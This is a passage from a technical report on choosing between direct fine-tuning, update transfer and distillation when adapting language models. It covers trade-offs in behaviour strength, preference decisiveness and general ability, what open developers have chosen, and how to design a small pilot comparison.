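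The choice is harder for the hidden behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B. Direct tuning expressed them 32.1 points more strongly but lost 31.7 points more decisiveness, while general ability was almost the same. The break-even weight is 1.01, so developers could reasonably choose either route. A researcher who needs a model with an obvious fault to study might prefer direct tuning. A laboratory that also cares whether its model can tell real things from invented ones has to count another 43.5 points against direct tuning, which lowers the break-even weight to 0.43 if both losses are weighted equally.

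If behaviour, decisiveness and general ability each have a weight of 1, the developer should use neither route, because both score slightly worse than the untouched Llama model. Direct tuning gained 47.4 points of behaviour but lost 43.2 of decisiveness and 5.9 of general ability, a net loss of 1.7. Transfer nearly tied with it, gaining 15.3 points of behaviour but losing 11.5 of decisiveness and 5.8 of general ability, a net loss of 2.0.

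The answer also changed after the next stage of training. After KTO, the models differed by 2.1 points in behaviour and 11.9 in decisiveness, which lowers the break-even to 0.18 and favours transfer. When the second stage was supervised fine-tuning instead, the directly tuned models ended with more consistent preferences. A developer should therefore calculate V for the model that will be released, once all its training is finished.

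### Which route suits which situation

The table gives a starting point for six common cases. "Controlled" means a team compared the routes or methods on the same model and data.

| Situation | Try first | Protection or repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand chat examples | Direct tuning, with update transfer as the rival | Low learning rate; some of the model's own replies in the data | Controlled for direct tuning against transfer, but not for rebuilding |
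| Many raw documents, to teach facts | Update transfer | If transfer teaches too little, direct tuning with chat replay, then distillation | Controlled for the two routes; distillation rests on one company's example |
| Values to instil, with full post-training available | Documents before post-training, conversations after it | Update transfer for trial versions; value tests after every stage | Controlled for damage from late documents, but not with full-length post-training |
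| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | The instruct model, if it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others | Fresh replies already limit forgetting | Controlled in small trials, with mixed results |
| Strict safety needs | An instruct model that already meets the limits | Safety examples in the data; tests of both kinds of refusal error; a safety patch if needed | Not controlled: no comparison of refusals from both starts |
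| No base weights released | Direct tuning | Low learning rate; documents rewritten as conversations; distillation from the original | Controlled for learning rate and format; one example for distillation |

The first row is less certain than it looks because update transfer did better in most published tests on chat data, though unsuitable examples may partly explain those results. Direct tuning comes first because it needs only one checkpoint and no merging, so a firm can quickly find out whether it has a problem to solve.

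Xu and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about starting reinforcement learning from a base model. Qwen3-8B gained 14.1 points in mathematics and 0.8 on unrelated tests with reinforcement learning, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it gained 16.0 in mathematics and lost 2.8 on the unrelated tests. The instruct model still has a large lead in everything the mathematics training doesn't cover.

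### What open developers have chosen

Developers who run their own post-training usually branch from a checkpoint that hasn't had any. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* shows every Olmo 3 branch starting after mid-training and long-context training. It doesn't give a reason, but the team was going to run post-training anyway, so starting there added nothing to C. Llama 3's developers repeated a cycle of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation six times. In each round, a reward model selected the best of several sampled replies for training, and the best models fed into the next round.

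Thinking Machines started from an instruction-tuned model for its internal assistant, because few organisations can reproduce a full post-training recipe. The *Intern-S1* team had both the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 available, ran a trial, and judged the instruct version an acceptable starting point.

Several developers now use distillation to combine skills without training on them one after another. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained more than ten specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and each gave token-by-token feedback on the student's own replies. Developers usually choose distillation for efficiency, because reinforcement learning gives only one score for a whole reply. Thinking Machines reproduces figures for one Qwen3 model in which distillation took 1,800 processor-hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920. The distilled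 model also scored higher on competition mathematics (74.4% against 67.6%). Those figures are for teaching a skill, and repairing one should take less computation.

### A cheap pilot

A developer can compare the routes on a sample of the data before paying for a full run. The first step is to write down the safety limits and how much each gain and loss will count, because weights chosen after the comparison can easily favour a preferred route.

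A pilot might use an 8-billion-parameter model and 5 million tokens of new data. The developer trains the instruct model at three learning rates, with and without a 30% mix of its own chat replies, and trains the base model at the same three rates. The developer then adds the weight changes from each base run to the instruct model at several strengths, which needs no more training. Finally, the developer distils the original instruct model into the best directly tuned one. With two random seeds per run, training takes about 16 A100-hours by the arithmetic above, plus time to generate replies and test the models. Rebuilding is worth including only if the developer has a post-training recipe good enough to release.

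The tests should cover the new task, using questions kept out of training, and every ability that was given a weight. For the help-desk firm, they would include IFEval, tool calls if its software uses them, dangerous requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. At least one test should require long written answers, because the collapse in school mathematics after direct tuning of Qwen3-14B did not show up in the average of four general tests. A laboratory instilling values would also test preference decisiveness and use the questions about real and made-up names.

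Testing several saved checkpoints lets the developer compare routes at equal success on the new task and see whether a sudden loss is temporary. If an ability stays low, the developer can briefly train the model on a few hundred old examples and test it on different ones. This helps show whether the ability is lost or only unused, and so whether to budget for a short repair or change route.

The pilot's tests are small, which limits what they can show. On 300 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the developer should count the individual answers that changed and ignore small differences in the average. A model that complies with none of 300 dangerous requests could still comply with about 1% of such requests overall. If the full project will use a larger model, the pilot may overstate the damage, because larger models have tended to forget less. If the best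 routes differ no more than two runs of the same route with different random seeds, the developer can choose the cheapest, which will usually be direct tuning.
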